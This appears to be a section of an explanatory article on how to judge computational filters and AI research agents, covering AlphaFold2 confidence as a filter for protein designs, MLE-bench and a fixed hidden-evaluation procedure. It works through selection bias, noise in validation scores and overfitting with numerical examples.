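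AlphaFold2 can also be wrong with high confidence about a whole class of designs. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* reports that, in a first round of designs for proteins built from repeated coils, those containing beta strands did poorly in the laboratory, although AlphaFold2 had predicted shapes close to the intended ones with high confidence. The team then looked for other measures to filter the next round. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* notes that designs rich in beta strands generally succeed less often than designs made of helices. A comparison of filters should therefore use the same type of protein throughout, because otherwise a filter could seem better only because it was tested on easier designs.

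Pass rates on a computer are not laboratory success rates, and they depend heavily on the cut-off. *AlphaDesign* describes a design method based on AlphaFold and also uses AlphaFold to evaluate the results:

| Computed test of a binder | 50 amino acids: share that pass | 100 amino acids: share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shape within 2 ångströms of the design, confidence above 70 out of 100 | 39.1% | 30.6% |
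| Predicted shape within 1 ångström, expected error at the point of contact below 10 ångströms | 6% | 2.7% |

An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Both rows cover the same designs. AlphaFold also guided the search, so neither pass rate is an independent estimate of how many binders would work.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 designs would work in the laboratory, and a filter passes 60% of the working designs but only 5% of the others. It passes 60 working designs and 495 failures, so the success rate rises from 1% to about 11%. Now suppose the search has already optimised the filter's score, so that half of the failures pass. The filter then passes 60 working designs and 4,950 failures, and the success rate is 1.2%, hardly better than the 1% without a filter.

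Laboratory tests of only the accepted designs cannot show whether the filter is good or the problem is easy, because the success rate without the filter is unknown. The team would also need to test designs chosen at random before filtering. In the first case, 100 random designs would yield about one success and 100 filtered designs about 11. The random sample is hard to justify in a project that needs a binder, because it costs as much to test as the filtered one and produces almost no useful proteins. It can be smaller if the team only wants to detect a large gain, but a sample of 20 would contain no successes about 80% of the time.

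### Machine-learning agents

AI agents that search for machine-learning solutions have a second measure that is easier to obtain, the score on a hidden set of test data. MLE-bench gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent writes and trains models, compares them on validation data and submits one. The submission's score on the test data determines whether it would have won a medal.

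The model with the best validation score is often not the best on the test data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

That figure overstates what a better choice could achieve, because test scores are partly luck. If 100 models are equally good and the noise in their test scores has a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 points better than average. Choosing that model by its test score and then reporting the same score counts the luck as a gain. Even a method that measured each model's true quality perfectly would seem to fall short of that figure.

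Earlier studies also found that long searches made the submissions worse, and attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to peculiarities of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead. In those systems, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a mediocre model could win through a lucky split. To test this, they introduced a stricter procedure:

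1. Before the search, they divide the labelled data once, at random. The agents train on 80% of it.
2. A separate program scores every candidate on the same 10%. The agents see the score but not the correct answers.
3. The last 10% plays no part in the search and decides which candidate to submit.

They ran their agent with and without this procedure on 30 of the competitions, three times each. The table gives the average *percentile rank*, roughly the share of entries on the Kaggle leaderboard that the submission beats. The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

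| Version of the agent | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents evaluate their own models | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation, but no parents: every model starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With the fixed evaluation, the results kept improving for three days. The lead over self-evaluation is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points. The last row suggests that a reliable score also helped in choosing parents, since the search that built on earlier models did better than one that started afresh each time.

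The fixed evaluation also allowed a direct test for overfitting. If the search had adapted to the 10% that guided it, choosing the submission by the untouched 10% should have given clearly better results. It made little difference, and the test results improved throughout even when the guiding 10% was also used to choose the submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not memorised data, caused the decline in earlier systems, though they expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

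The experiment supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. There was little overfitting over 72 hours, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, because the new procedure simultaneously fixed the split, hid the answers, took scoring away from the agents and separated the final choice from the search. Some of the old failures were not caused by noise. In one, faulty evaluation code returned a perfect validation score for any split, so a fresh split would not have corrected it. The lead was also already 16.5 points after three hours, which is hard to explain by the length of the search. Repeating the experiment with the other safeguards but a new split for every candidate would show how much of the lead comes from noise.

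A fixed split should help the search detect much smaller improvements, because testing every model on the same easy and hard examples makes the differences between their scores less noisy. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If each is tested on a different set of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error falls to about 0.7 points if both are tested on the same 1,000 examples, only one of them is right on 50 of those, and they match on the rest.

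The drawback is that the agents cannot train on 20% of the labelled data. This matters less for large competition datasets than for a set of 40 active molecules. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, builds a similar separation into its software. Agents see only validation scores, and the software tests the code with the best validation score once, at the end.

Another way to look for overfitting needs no extra data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines how much information about the validation set reaches an agent's final strategy, and whether a failure to compress that strategy can reveal that it exploits the set. The arithmetic is the same as for inflation by selection. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million strategies. If 20 bits are enough to specify the winner, and the way of describing strategies was fixed before anyone saw the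 validation data, luck can add only about 5 standard deviations to its score on average. A strategy that needs thousands of bits could contain the answers to particular validation examples, and this bound would not rule that out.
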